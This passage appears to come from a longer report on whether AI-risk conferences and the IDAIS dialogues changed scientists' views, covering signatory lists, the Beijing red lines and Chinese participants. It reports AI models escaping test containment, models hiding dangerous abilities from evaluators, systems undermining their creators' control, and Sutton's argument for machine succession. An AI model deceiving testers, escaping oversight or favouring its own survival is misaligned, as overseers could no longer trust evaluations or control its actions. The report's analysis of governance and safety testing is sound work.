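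In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Hinton, called for an international body to oversee standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. LeCun did not sign. Several AI models had broken out of poorly secured tests that year and compromised outside computers, and he argued that these incidents were mainly engineering failures and did not point to an existential risk. He could have held that view and still signed, because better containment is a sensible remedy for bad engineering. His refusal is informative mainly because he has explained his opinion so often elsewhere.

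Bengio thinks people exaggerate how much he and LeCun disagree. According to the interviewer's summary in GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks*, he believes they both consider the threat possible, but differ about when it might arrive and whether the industry can contain it. LeCun might describe his own position differently. But Bengio's account fits LeCun's view that language models are a dead end. If they are, human-level AI will have to come from some other method, and nobody can say much yet about how dangerous that method will be. Bengio reasoned in much the same way until 2023.

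The comparison suggests that attending Asilomar was not enough to persuade a mainstream scientist, and evidently neither was ChatGPT. The two men reached different conclusions because they disagreed on a technical question, how far existing methods would go. At a conference they could learn each other's reasons, but they couldn't settle that question in 2017, because the systems they disagree about did not yet exist.

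### Who signed the 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't commit signatories to a probability, a date or a policy. But a sceptic would have found it far harder to sign than FLI's letter, because it names extinction and can't be read as being about more ordinary problems, such as faults in hospital software.

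Of the 77 people with biographies in FLI's participant list for Puerto Rico, 25 are also on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 list of signatories, as it stood in October 2024. This count comes from comparing the two lists, and the Center did not check how many of its signatories had been to FLI's conferences. Eleven of the 25 are among the twenty people who came from risk organisations. Of the nine professors who best fit the description of a mainstream scientist, only Bart Selman and Michael Osborne are on the 2023 list. The other seven are Thomas Dietterich, Francesca Rossi, Tom Mitchell, Richard Sutton, Tomaso Poggio, Margaret Boden and David Parkes.

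| People with biographies in the 2015 list | Number | On the 2023 list |
|---|---|---|
| From risk organisations | 20 | 11 |
| Mainstream professors | 9 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 48 | 12 |
| Total | 77 | 25 |

The twelve others include the three founders of DeepMind and several people who already worked on AI risk or soon would, such as Russell and Paul Christiano. They also include the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the psychologist Joshua Greene and two researchers who had come from Google, Ilya Sutskever and Nancy Chang.

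A missing name is poor evidence of disagreement. Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk are not on the list, and nobody would conclude that they think extinction from AI is impossible. Of the six people who came to Puerto Rico from Bostrom's institute, only the philosopher Toby Ord is on it. People may have missed the request, disliked public statements, worried about their employer's reaction or objected to the comparison with nuclear war. Such reasons must be common, since nine of the twenty people from the risk organisations are missing, and nearly all of them presumably thought the risk was serious.

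The mainstream professors signed less often, at 22 percent compared with 55 percent of the other group, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. If both groups had been equally willing to sign, a gap at least this large in the same direction would have occurred about one time in nine. FLI reported in 2015 that essentially everyone at the conference had signed its letter, but far from all of them signed a later text that mentioned extinction.

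Half of the Asilomar panel that included Bengio and LeCun signed in 2023: Bengio, Demis Hassabis, Anca Dragan of Berkeley and Guru Banavar, then at IBM. The other half, LeCun, Oren Etzioni, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Tom Gruber of Apple, are not on the list. The Decoder noted at the time that LeCun and his employer, Meta, were missing.

Some of the signatures are more surprising than the absences. Eric Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, both signed the statement calling the prevention of extinction a global priority. Vincent Conitzer, one of FLI's first grant-holders, signed too, though in 2016 he had called the threat remote. He may have thought that AI had changed a lot in seven years, or he may have changed his mind altogether. His FLI grant could have contributed, but he signed six months after the release of ChatGPT, along with hundreds of academics who had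 never received an FLI grant.

### Changes of belief, work and public behaviour

Changing one's mind about catastrophe is different from starting a new research project or becoming more willing to voice an existing worry. The table sorts Bengio, LeCun and eight guests from the Puerto Rico conference by the clearest change in each, whatever its cause. Interest before the conference matters because it limits how much the meeting could have added.

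| Person | Interest on record before attending | On the 2023 list | Clearest later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Signed the 2015 letter | Yes | Changed belief |
| Selman | Co-chaired the 2009 panel | Yes | Changed belief, gradually |
| Sutskever | None in his FLI biography | Yes | Changed research topic |
| Dietterich | None in his FLI biography | No | Changed research topic |
| Rossi | Co-chaired an AAAI ethics committee | No | Larger public role |
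| Sutton | None in his FLI biography | No | Speaks publicly, but welcomes the prospect |
| Agüera y Arcas | None in his FLI biography | No | Speaks publicly, as a sceptic |
| Shanahan | Finished a book on the singularity | No | No visible change |
| Mitchell | Served on the 2009 panel | No | No visible change |
| LeCun | Signed the 2015 letter | No | No visible change |

Selman's change of view is the easiest to follow because he left a record at each stage, from the reassuring report of 2009 to the statement of 2023, and took a stronger position each time. In February 2017, when he wanted only some specialists to work on the risk, he told Conn that he had always viewed AI as "a fairly academic discipline" with no direct effect on society, and that this was changing very fast. He attributed his change of view to progress in AI and its growing use. He was already citing that progress when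 he arrived in Puerto Rico, so the conference can't have been what first changed his mind. He never came to oppose the technology. In the 2017 interview he said that AI was something to embrace, and that people might for some years be in more danger from "dumb AI", such as a car that doesn't brake because it hasn't recognised a pedestrian.

Sutskever changed his work the most. In his 2015 biography, the Future of Life Institute noted that he had studied under Hinton but mentioned no interest in safety. At the end of that year he left his job to found OpenAI with Musk and others. In 2023 he began co-leading an OpenAI team meant to work out how to align superintelligent systems, and in 2024 he left and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which intends to build safe superintelligence and no other product. Both he and Musk had been in Puerto Rico, so the conference may have affected whom he later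 worked with. But he did not move into alignment full-time until eight years later, after he had worked with OpenAI's models. His career also shows that accepting the danger does not settle what a researcher should do about it. LeCun's complaint about Amodei applies to Sutskever as well, because he has responded to the risk of superintelligence by trying to build superintelligence.

Dietterich's new topic, the unfamiliar objects he studied with his FLI grant, was narrower. He did not have to expect a catastrophe to work on it, or to write the article on the risks of AI that he and Horvitz published in October 2015. The article appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine that reaches computer scientists of every kind. One risk they discussed was a machine that carries out its instructions too literally, like the enchanted broom in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. This is a mild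 form of the alignment problem, and it was unusual for a serving president of AAAI to write about it for such a wide audience.

Rossi became a more public figure after 2015, but she had already chosen AI ethics as her subject. She joined IBM, where she came to lead the company's work in that field, and was president of AAAI from 2022 to 2024. Mitchell had also been involved for years, through the 2009 panel and as a member of the standing committee of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study of AI. His best-known later contribution to public debate was a 2024 US National Academies report on AI and the workforce, for which he was co-chair. Employment had taken up much of the Puerto Rico programme, and a guest could leave more interested in that than in the risk of extinction.

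Murray Shanahan wrote about superhuman AI before and after the conference, from 2017 partly as a researcher at DeepMind. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, he and two colleagues argued that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part, and warned that one playing a character that wants to survive could still do real harm. He evidently takes dangerous behaviour by AI seriously, yet he is not on the 2023 list, which is another reason not to infer much from a missing name.

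Sutton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas disagree with FLI for different reasons. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", Sutton argued that machines would eventually become more capable than people and take over their leading role, and that people should prepare for this rather than resist it. He accepts much of what Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky predict, but not their view that it would be a disaster. Andrew Barto, his textbook co-author, signed the statement on extinction. Agüera y Arcas rejected the prediction itself. In a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, he and three co-authors called existential risk from AI an illusion and argued that fear of it drew attention away from harms already happening.

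Both men were willing to speak up. They heard the arguments first-hand in Puerto Rico, engaged with them over several years and reached conclusions that FLI would not have wanted. Organisers who bring sceptics into a discussion can expect some of them to become better informed but remain sceptical.

### Respectable, but not persuasive?

These careers fit the view that the first two conferences made it respectable to discuss catastrophic AI risk without persuading many people that the risk was large. Bengio's 2017 interview supports this view well. He came home with new respect for people he had not known and a sense that researchers ought to speak up, but he kept his old opinion about the danger for another six years. Selman observed much more agreement at Asilomar that researchers had to think about safety, but that is easier to agree on than the claim that AI might kill everyone.

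The timing also supports this. Most of the strongest declarations by mainstream guests described here date from 2023 or later, soon after systems appeared that ordinary users could try for themselves. If the conferences had persuaded people of the danger, these declarations should have come in the two or three years after each meeting. Hinton, who did not attend the Puerto Rico conference, became alarmed in the same months as Bengio and is the first name on the 2023 list.

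But the claim about respectability is weaker than it looks. The Center for AI Safety explained in 2023 that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that it hoped its statement would create common knowledge of how many experts shared those concerns. FLI had set out to do much the same in 2015, and there would have been little need to repeat the effort if the conferences had fully succeeded. When the journalist David Remnick asked why nobody had foreseen the danger sooner, Bengio replied, according to WNYC Studios, that "a marginal group" had. That group had by then held three large conferences, one of which Bengio had attended.

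Progress in AI could also have made the subject respectable on its own. A researcher who would have been embarrassed to talk about superintelligence in 2013 had less reason to be once programs could beat the best human players at Go, as DeepMind's did in 2016. Nobody can know how much the conferences sped up the change, but they probably brought some of it forward, because they gave a senior researcher like Dietterich a grant and a like-minded audience when few other funders were interested.

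A defender of the conferences could answer that making AI risk a respectable subject was useful even if it persuaded nobody at the time. When Bengio wanted to read about AI safety in 2023, a technical literature existed, and FLI's grants had paid for part of it. If the subject had still been taboo, he might have taken longer to look into it, and his colleagues might have found it easier to ignore him. This argument is plausible, and it would mean that the meetings did most of their good through people they had failed to persuade. It is also nearly impossible to test, because anyone who accepts it would expect no change of opinion at the conference itself and would give the conference part of the credit for any later change.

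## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, some months after he became alarmed about AI, Bengio helped convene a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The other convenors were Stuart Russell; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Two of the four convenors worked in Beijing, whereas FLI's guests at Asilomar in 2017 had noticed that they had few good contacts among Chinese researchers.

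The convenors wanted to "build a shared understanding of risks from advanced AI systems", according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), an announcement by the non-profit FAR.AI. They also wanted to inform talks between governments and to prepare for cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction. Only the first aim involves changing anyone's opinion of the danger, so a meeting could achieve the other two even if everyone who came was already worried.

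### Organisers, money and format

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, ran the first meeting together with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research centre, and the Ditchley Foundation. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who worked on it with FAR.AI, then founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF) to continue the series, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. SAIF began as a project within FAR.AI, which announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that SAIF had become an independent non-profit. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity. SAIF describes its mission as driving "global coordination that minimizes extreme AI risks".

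IDAIS's own page states that SAIF takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. This matters because the signatories ask governments to regulate those laboratories. Two foundations account for about $1.6 million of SAIF's income. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants totalling $1,167,513 for SAIF's work on AI policy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues themselves. Open Philanthropy had considered AI risk a serious cause since 2015, so although SAIF was independent of the companies, it was not independent of people who already worried about AI.

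The meetings last two to four days. A few dozen scientists and governance specialists discuss a theme, draft a statement and sign it. At three meetings they then presented the statement to others, who were Chinese officials and company executives in Beijing and Shanghai, and policymakers and former heads of state in Venice. IDAIS participants sign or refuse the whole text, whereas guests at Asilomar voted on each principle separately. The IDAIS organisers do not report which clauses participants argued about or which proposals failed.

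The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, classes the first two meetings as Track II dialogue in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The label fits in that the participants mostly hold academic or private posts and come from rival states. But the early Pugwash participants valued private talks that committed nobody, whereas IDAIS participants publish a signed list of demands. Signing is riskier than talking for a scientist whose government dislikes the demands. The organisers may therefore have to choose between stronger demands and more signatories.

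Some of the signatories were also close to government. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, was a senior official at Singapore's Infocomm and Media Development Authority. Chinese officials attended part of the Beijing meeting, and Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described their attendance as a sign of tacit official endorsement. That may be true, but officials also attend meetings to learn what foreigners are saying.

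### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and its statement is dated 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened. IDAIS (2023) was much blunter than FLI's 2015 letter, which had mentioned only "pitfalls". It warned of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether" and said that AI might pose an existential risk in the coming decades. It added that even aligned systems could destabilise institutions or take power from them.

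The signatories wanted governments to require developers to register any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. Governments would also monitor large data centres, track accidents and have outsiders audit the most advanced developers. The signatories did not say where the red lines should be, but if a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy at once. Nobody could do this reliably for an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded, which may be why the signatories wanted developers to show during training, as well as before release, that their systems would not cross a red line.

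They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and asked governments to fund outside safety research in the same proportion.

The convenors emphasised different parts of this programme in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research, and Yao called for people to work together as a global community. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before they trained or deployed a system. Russell said that if they could not, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The statement accommodates both Zhang's request and Russell's, though an executive could accept the first and fight the second in court.

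### The red lines drawn in Beijing

The second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024 at a hotel beside Beijing's Summer Palace, produced the best-known of the statements. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed five limits and said they would add to them at later dialogues:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
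- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it is likely or able to cross any of the other lines.

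Three of these lines, on copying, cyberattacks and deception, limit what a system is able to do. A model that could copy itself but had never tried would already have crossed the line. This is strict, but it allows regulators to test a model before release. The line on power limits only what a system does, so a regulator would need to observe its behaviour and decide how much influence is "undue". Other words in the list also require judgement. A chemistry textbook increases a reader's ability to design a weapon, and the signatories did not specify how much help from a chatbot would count as substantial. They acknowledged the gap and asked for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them.

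Tests for the other four lines are reliable only if the line on deception holds. Suppose that ten models can copy themselves, and six of them can recognise a test and hide the ability. A test that catches every model showing the ability will find four, and the regulator will clear the other six. A regulator who cannot rule out deception therefore learns little from a clean result. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who were to use rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof to show that their systems would not cross the lines.

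Their plan for enforcing the lines was more ambitious than anything in the Ditchley Park text. Each country would register large models and training runs and adopt rules that met a common global standard. International auditors would check those rules, and a country that failed would lose access to the world market for its AI. This would give even a government that did not believe in the danger a commercial reason to comply. But the governments that control the largest markets would have to keep out one another's products, and they are the least able to agree. The signatories also repeated the request for a third of research budgets.

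On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. Their enthusiasm may have been sincere, but FAR.AI was an organiser, and officials are likely to be polite to a delegation of famous scientists.

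### Venice, September 2024

SAIF held the third meeting in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024 with the Berggruen Institute, which Gardels had co-founded. Participants discussed verification, warning thresholds and the new government institutes for AI safety. They called AI safety a "global public good", a phrase the Ditchley Park signatories had already used. In economics, a public good benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. If researchers in one country discover how to keep AI under control, every other country is safer too, so each government is tempted to leave the expense to others. The signatories wanted states to cooperate on safety research even while they competed to build more capable AI.

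IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) describes how the Beijing red lines might work in practice. Regulators would set an early-warning threshold somewhat short of each line. A model below every threshold would need only limited tests, but if a model crossed one, its developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design was safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. After release, the developer would keep monitoring the model, and automatic checks would shut it down if it operated in conditions the safety case had not covered.

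The standard for a safety case is very demanding. The same signatories wrote that "we have not yet developed the necessary science to control" advanced AI. If that is right, no developer could currently produce an analysis that would convince the scientific community, and a state that applied the rule strictly would ban models above the threshold until the science improved. The signatories did not state this implication. Some may have welcomed it, and others may have expected regulators to accept a weaker analysis.

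States would also need a way to check one another's claims. The signatories proposed audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. These might one day let a government confirm that a rival had declared its large training runs, without seeing the rival's secrets. The signatories also asked for funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research, which was less exact than the one-third they had asked for in Beijing.

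Futurism found the statement vague about the risks themselves. The complaint was fair, since the signatories wrote at length about institutions but said little about how people might lose control of AI or what would happen next. This made the statement more useful to officials than to sceptics, who would learn what the scientists wanted governments to do but not why they thought a catastrophe plausible.

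### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth meeting, from 22 to 25 July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive people and might escape human control. SAIF's partners were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. Hinton, Russell and the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, attended. The meeting took place alongside the World AI Conference, China's main public event on AI. A *Special Edition* of the newsletter AI Safety in China called the resulting text the "Shanghai Consensus".

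The signatories wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave case studies. A system has the capability if it can mislead a tester when instructed to, and the propensity if it sometimes does so without instruction. Neither shows that a system could stay out of human control for long, so the claim is narrower than the Ditchley Park warning about systems that escape. But it concerns systems that other scientists can examine, so a sceptic can check the evidence rather than argue about predictions for the 2040s.

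According to IDAIS, the signatories wanted developers to evaluate advanced models rigorously and to monitor them before and after release. They also asked for an international body to coordinate "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and for research on systems that are safe by design and don't need safeguards added later. The scientists again took the statement to senior officials and executives. On 24 July, Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, met Hinton and other guests of the World AI Conference, TMTPost reported.

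### London, April 2026

SAIF and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. All four convenors attended. The participants took up a new subject, what criminals, terrorists and lone individuals could do with AI, and set aside loss of control. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) published the statement in English and Chinese.

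The signatories predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level powers of cyberattack within a year. They thought some damage was now likely, but that urgent action could keep it from becoming society-wide. This forecast can soon be checked, although people may dispute which powers count as "state-level". The signatories expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They cited controlled studies in which AI helped with virology protocols substantially more than internet access alone did, and noted that by mid-2025 it could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work.

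The signatories asked governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and to develop their own capacity to test advanced models. Models with dangerous hacking abilities would go first to vetted defenders, who could repair weaknesses before a wider release. A legal compact, not just voluntary promises, would set when a developer had to test a model and delay it. The signatories also wanted developers to remove dangerous biological information from the training data of open models, and governments to require companies that synthesise genetic material to screen every order. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

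The London signatories did not mention red lines. Yet they described systems that could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, which is close to the ability the Beijing signatories had wanted to forbid two years earlier. The evidence on virology is also relevant to the red line on weapons. The London signatories could have said whether AI had crossed either line, or explained why it had not. Without that judgement, a government could reasonably question the purpose of the lines.

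The subject probably changed for a practical reason. The American and Chinese governments both have an interest in stopping criminal gangs from shutting down hospitals, and they can work on that without admitting that their own companies are building something uncontrollable. But a scientist who considers loss of control a fantasy could agree with nearly all of the London text, which mentions it once, near the end, as one of the risks ahead. A London signature is therefore weaker evidence of concern about loss of control than a signature from Ditchley Park.

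### How the demands changed

| Meeting | Loss of control | Main requests to states |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | A serious risk from future systems | Register and audit powerful models; be able to shut them down |
| Beijing, 2024 | A possible catastrophe within our lifetimes | Enforce five red lines; make market access depend on an international audit |
| Venice, 2024 | A catastrophe that could come at any time | Create an international body; require safety cases; fund verification |
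| Shanghai, 2025 | Some systems already undermine control | Require testing and monitoring; agree on red lines that others can verify |
| London, 2026 | One of several later risks | Protect infrastructure; test and delay dangerous models; screen genetic orders |

Each statement placed the danger sooner than the last, from "the coming decades" in 2023 to "today already" in 2025. But the danger the signatories described also changed, from an escape from human control to behaviour that makes control harder. The word "existential" appears in the Ditchley Park and Beijing texts but not in the Venice and London texts. The participants may have become less worried about extinction, or they may have decided that officials would listen more readily to other words.

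The signatories' requests to states grew more elaborate up to Venice, but by London they were narrower and easier to carry out. A health ministry could begin screening orders for genetic material next year, whereas nobody knows how to begin excluding a great power from the world market for AI. The shift doesn't show that any individual changed their mind, because the signatories were not the same each time.

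### Who signed

The IDAIS page shows who signed each of the first three statements. Twenty people signed at Ditchley Park, 25 in Beijing and 33 in Venice, for a total of 78 signatures by 47 people. The two tables sort them by the country and kind of work of each signer's main post, as listed on the page. IDAIS did not do this sorting, and a few cases are debatable. For example, Gillian Hadfield taught in Toronto at the time of the Beijing meeting, but the page lists her at Johns Hopkins in the United States.

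| Country of main post | Ditchley Park | Beijing | Venice | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4 | 13 | 12 | 17 |
| United States | 9 | 7 | 12 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Singapore | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Elsewhere in Europe | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 25 | 33 | 47 |

More than a third of the IDAIS signatories worked in China, so the series filled the most serious gap in FLI's guest list at Asilomar. The first three lists of signatories still included no one working in India, Japan, Africa or Latin America.

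| Kind of work | Ditchley Park | Beijing | Venice | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and AI research | 11 | 14 | 17 | 22 |
| Governance, law and policy | 4 | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| Staff of SAIF and FAR.AI | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Company heads and investors | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Physics, mathematics and philosophy | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 25 | 33 | 47 |

Fewer than half of the 47 participants were AI researchers, although the organisers usually describe them as scientists. Five were staff members who signed statements that their own organisations had arranged. Hardly any were natural scientists, so the series has done little to reach physicists or biologists, even though the London participants discussed biological weapons at length.

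Eleven people signed all three statements: the four convenors, three organisers (Heide, McGurk and Gleave), and Hadfield, Dawn Song, Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang. Another nine signed two. In Venice, 19 of the 33 signatories had signed an earlier statement. This overlap is an advantage for a diplomatic exchange, because people who meet repeatedly can learn whom to trust. An organiser who wanted to reach as many unconvinced researchers as possible would give more places to newcomers.

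Signatory counts for the later meetings are less exact. TMTPost reported that Hinton signed in Shanghai with more than 20 other experts. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four convenors and mentions many others.

Attendance and signatures did not always match. Lee and the Chinese officials came to the second day in Beijing but are not among the signatories. Hinton signed the Venice statement, and Futurism described him as mixing with Zhang there, but IDAIS does not name him among the scientists who gathered. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed it, but she arrived on the second day, after the scientists had spent the first on the discussions behind the statement. Her name may have helped the text reach governments, but her signature does not show that those discussions persuaded her.

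### How many could have been sceptics?

SAIF does not appear to have published a survey of what participants thought before they came, so the number of sceptics is unknown. The signatory lists give a rough upper limit. Of the 20 people who signed at Ditchley Park, four had convened the meeting to prevent outcomes as bad as extinction, and three worked for the organisers. Max Tegmark had co-founded FLI, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell led an alignment research group at MIT. That leaves at most 11 people whom the meeting could have converted, and some of them were probably already convinced.

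The dialogue in Beijing could have persuaded fewer signatories that AI was dangerous. Twelve of the 25 had already signed a statement at Ditchley Park that AI might pose an existential risk. Hinton had spent most of a year warning the public, and Toby Ord had worked on existential risk since before the Puerto Rico conference. Robert Trager of Oxford specialised in the governance of AI, and Yang Yaodong headed an alignment laboratory at Peking University. The other nine were Kwok-Yan Lam of Singapore and eight people from China: two policy specialists, two leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, an investor, and senior figures from the companies Zhipu, ByteDance and RealAI. If the dialogue persuaded any of the signatories, it was probably one of these nine.

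Fourteen people signed for the first time in Venice. Half of them worked in governance or policy, and two others were SAIF staff.

The best-known Western sceptics, LeCun, Ng, Etzioni, Sutton and Agüera y Arcas, signed none of the first three statements. The published lists don't show whether the organisers invited some of them and were refused, or whether a sceptic attended and argued but didn't sign.

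### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore's government hosted the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, where participants drew up a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. Some of them had also taken part in IDAIS, including Trager and SAIF's Saad Siddiqui, who had both signed in Venice. People from Tsinghua, Google DeepMind and several European institutes also took part, as did Rumman Chowdhury, whose organisation, Humane Intelligence, tests AI for present-day harms such as bias.

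According to Euronews (2025), the participants wanted research on thresholds for when to intervene, on measuring AI's present effects and forecasting later ones, and on more accurate tests. They did not ask governments to register models or shut anything down. One topic was how to test for dangerous behaviour, including cases in which AI operates outside human control. Someone who thinks such cases will never occur can still agree that good tests would settle the matter. FLI's research-priorities document had appealed to doubters in much the same way in 2015.

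Singapore held a second exchange in May 2026, a month after the IDAIS meeting in London, and the participants again limited themselves to research. Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains that they revised the list because companies were deploying more capable autonomous agents and misuse had grown. The organisers hoped to attract public and private investment so that safety research would keep pace with the technology.

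A text of this kind can attract a wider range of people, including civil servants who could not publicly tell their own governments what to do, but a signature is weaker evidence of what the signer believes. The early IDAIS statements were strong enough for a signature to show what someone believed, but anyone who disagreed had good reason to stay away. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who signed in Beijing and Venice, gave Euronews a reason for rivals to cooperate even if they disagree about the risk of extinction. He said governments do not want nuclear accidents in rival countries, because such accidents are not in their own interest.

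### Agreement before the meeting

Ord attended the Beijing meeting and told Silicon UK that on AI safety and the red lines "there was remarkable agreement". The agreement is less surprising given that the organisers filled many of the places with people who had already signed a similar text. FLI's guests included at least a few people who were openly doubtful. IDAIS is therefore a weaker test than FLI's meetings of whether discussion changes the minds of mainstream scientists, and its statements should not count as evidence of what Chinese or Western AI researchers in general believe.

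SAIF could answer that it never set out to run such a test, and that people who agree about a danger may still fail to act on it. Imagine two governments that both want AI to stay under control. If both restrain their developers, each gains 4 points. If both race, each gains 2. A government that races while the other holds back gains 3, and the one that held back gets nothing. Let p be the probability that the other side will show restraint. Restraint is then the better choice if

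4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which is true when p is greater than two-thirds. A government that puts p at 50 percent will race, even though it would prefer that nobody did. If its scientists come home from Beijing and convince it that p is really 75 percent, restraint becomes the better choice. Nobody in this story has changed his or her opinion of AI. The dialogue worked by informing each side about the other.

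The result depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 points, a government would do better to race whatever it expected its rival to do, and friendly scientists could not help. Changing the outcome would require penalties for cheating and a way to detect it, which is why the Venice signatories asked for both. The scientists must also know something about their own governments. If Yao and Zhang agree with Bengio but cannot predict what Chinese leaders will do, the American side learns only that some eminent Chinese scientists are worried.

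The evidence that the dialogues influenced governments comes mostly from the dialogues' supporters. The ITU report credits Track II meetings, including the first two dialogues, with informing official negotiations. In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang went further, saying that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as a reference when forming their policies. Zhang is well placed to know, but he is also one of the convenors, and he did not name a policy. A policy clause copied from one of the statements would be much better evidence, as would an official's account of relying on one.

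## Views of the Chinese participants before and after the dialogues

Zhang Ya-Qin says that governments drew on the IDAIS statements. He and his Chinese colleagues could have influenced policy in this way without changing their own minds, so any claim that the dialogues changed their views needs separate evidence.

The Chinese participants' public remarks are harder to interpret than Bengio's. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay that draws largely on Chinese-language sources, prudent Chinese scholars rarely voice opinions that conflict with party guidelines, but they have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership hasn't settled on a policy. Translation is also difficult, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Party leaders had long asked for AI that was *anquan* and controllable. Sheehan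 (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, thought the context suggested that they meant national control over the technology and weren't particularly worried about machines escaping human control.

### What the participants had already said

Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was especially outspoken before the series began. He signed FLI's pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and defended both in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (Zeng, 2023), which the state-run newspaper Global Times carried that June. He wrote that a future superintelligence might regard people as people regard ants and compete with them for resources. He was more concerned that existing AI, which only seems intelligent, might make a lethal mistake because it doesn't understand what death is, and that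 people might not notice in time. In July, three months before the first dialogue, he told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*.

Zeng then signed the first three IDAIS statements. At the end of April 2026 he joined a discussion that the US senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has the transcript. Zeng again said that people misunderstand existing AI and that this alone could lead to catastrophe, and Sanders read Zeng's comparison with ants back to him. In 2023 Zeng had wanted a global AI safety committee, and by 2026 he also supported the statement against developing superintelligence.

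He told the panel that nobody may ever be able to prove mathematically that an AI system is completely safe, and cited Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Yet he had signed the Beijing statement, which let developers offer a mathematical proof that their systems would not cross the red lines. The two positions can be reconciled, because Turing showed that no single procedure can answer certain questions about every possible program, but an engineer can still prove things about one program designed to make proof possible.

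Andrew Yao had mentioned AI safety in public talks since about 2020, and Sheehan reports that he did so more often and more urgently in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In October 2023, the month of the first dialogue, Yao, Bengio and Hinton co-wrote a paper with others that warned of human extinction. They asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, a request that also appears in the Ditchley Park statement. Yao was therefore already worried when he helped to convene the series.

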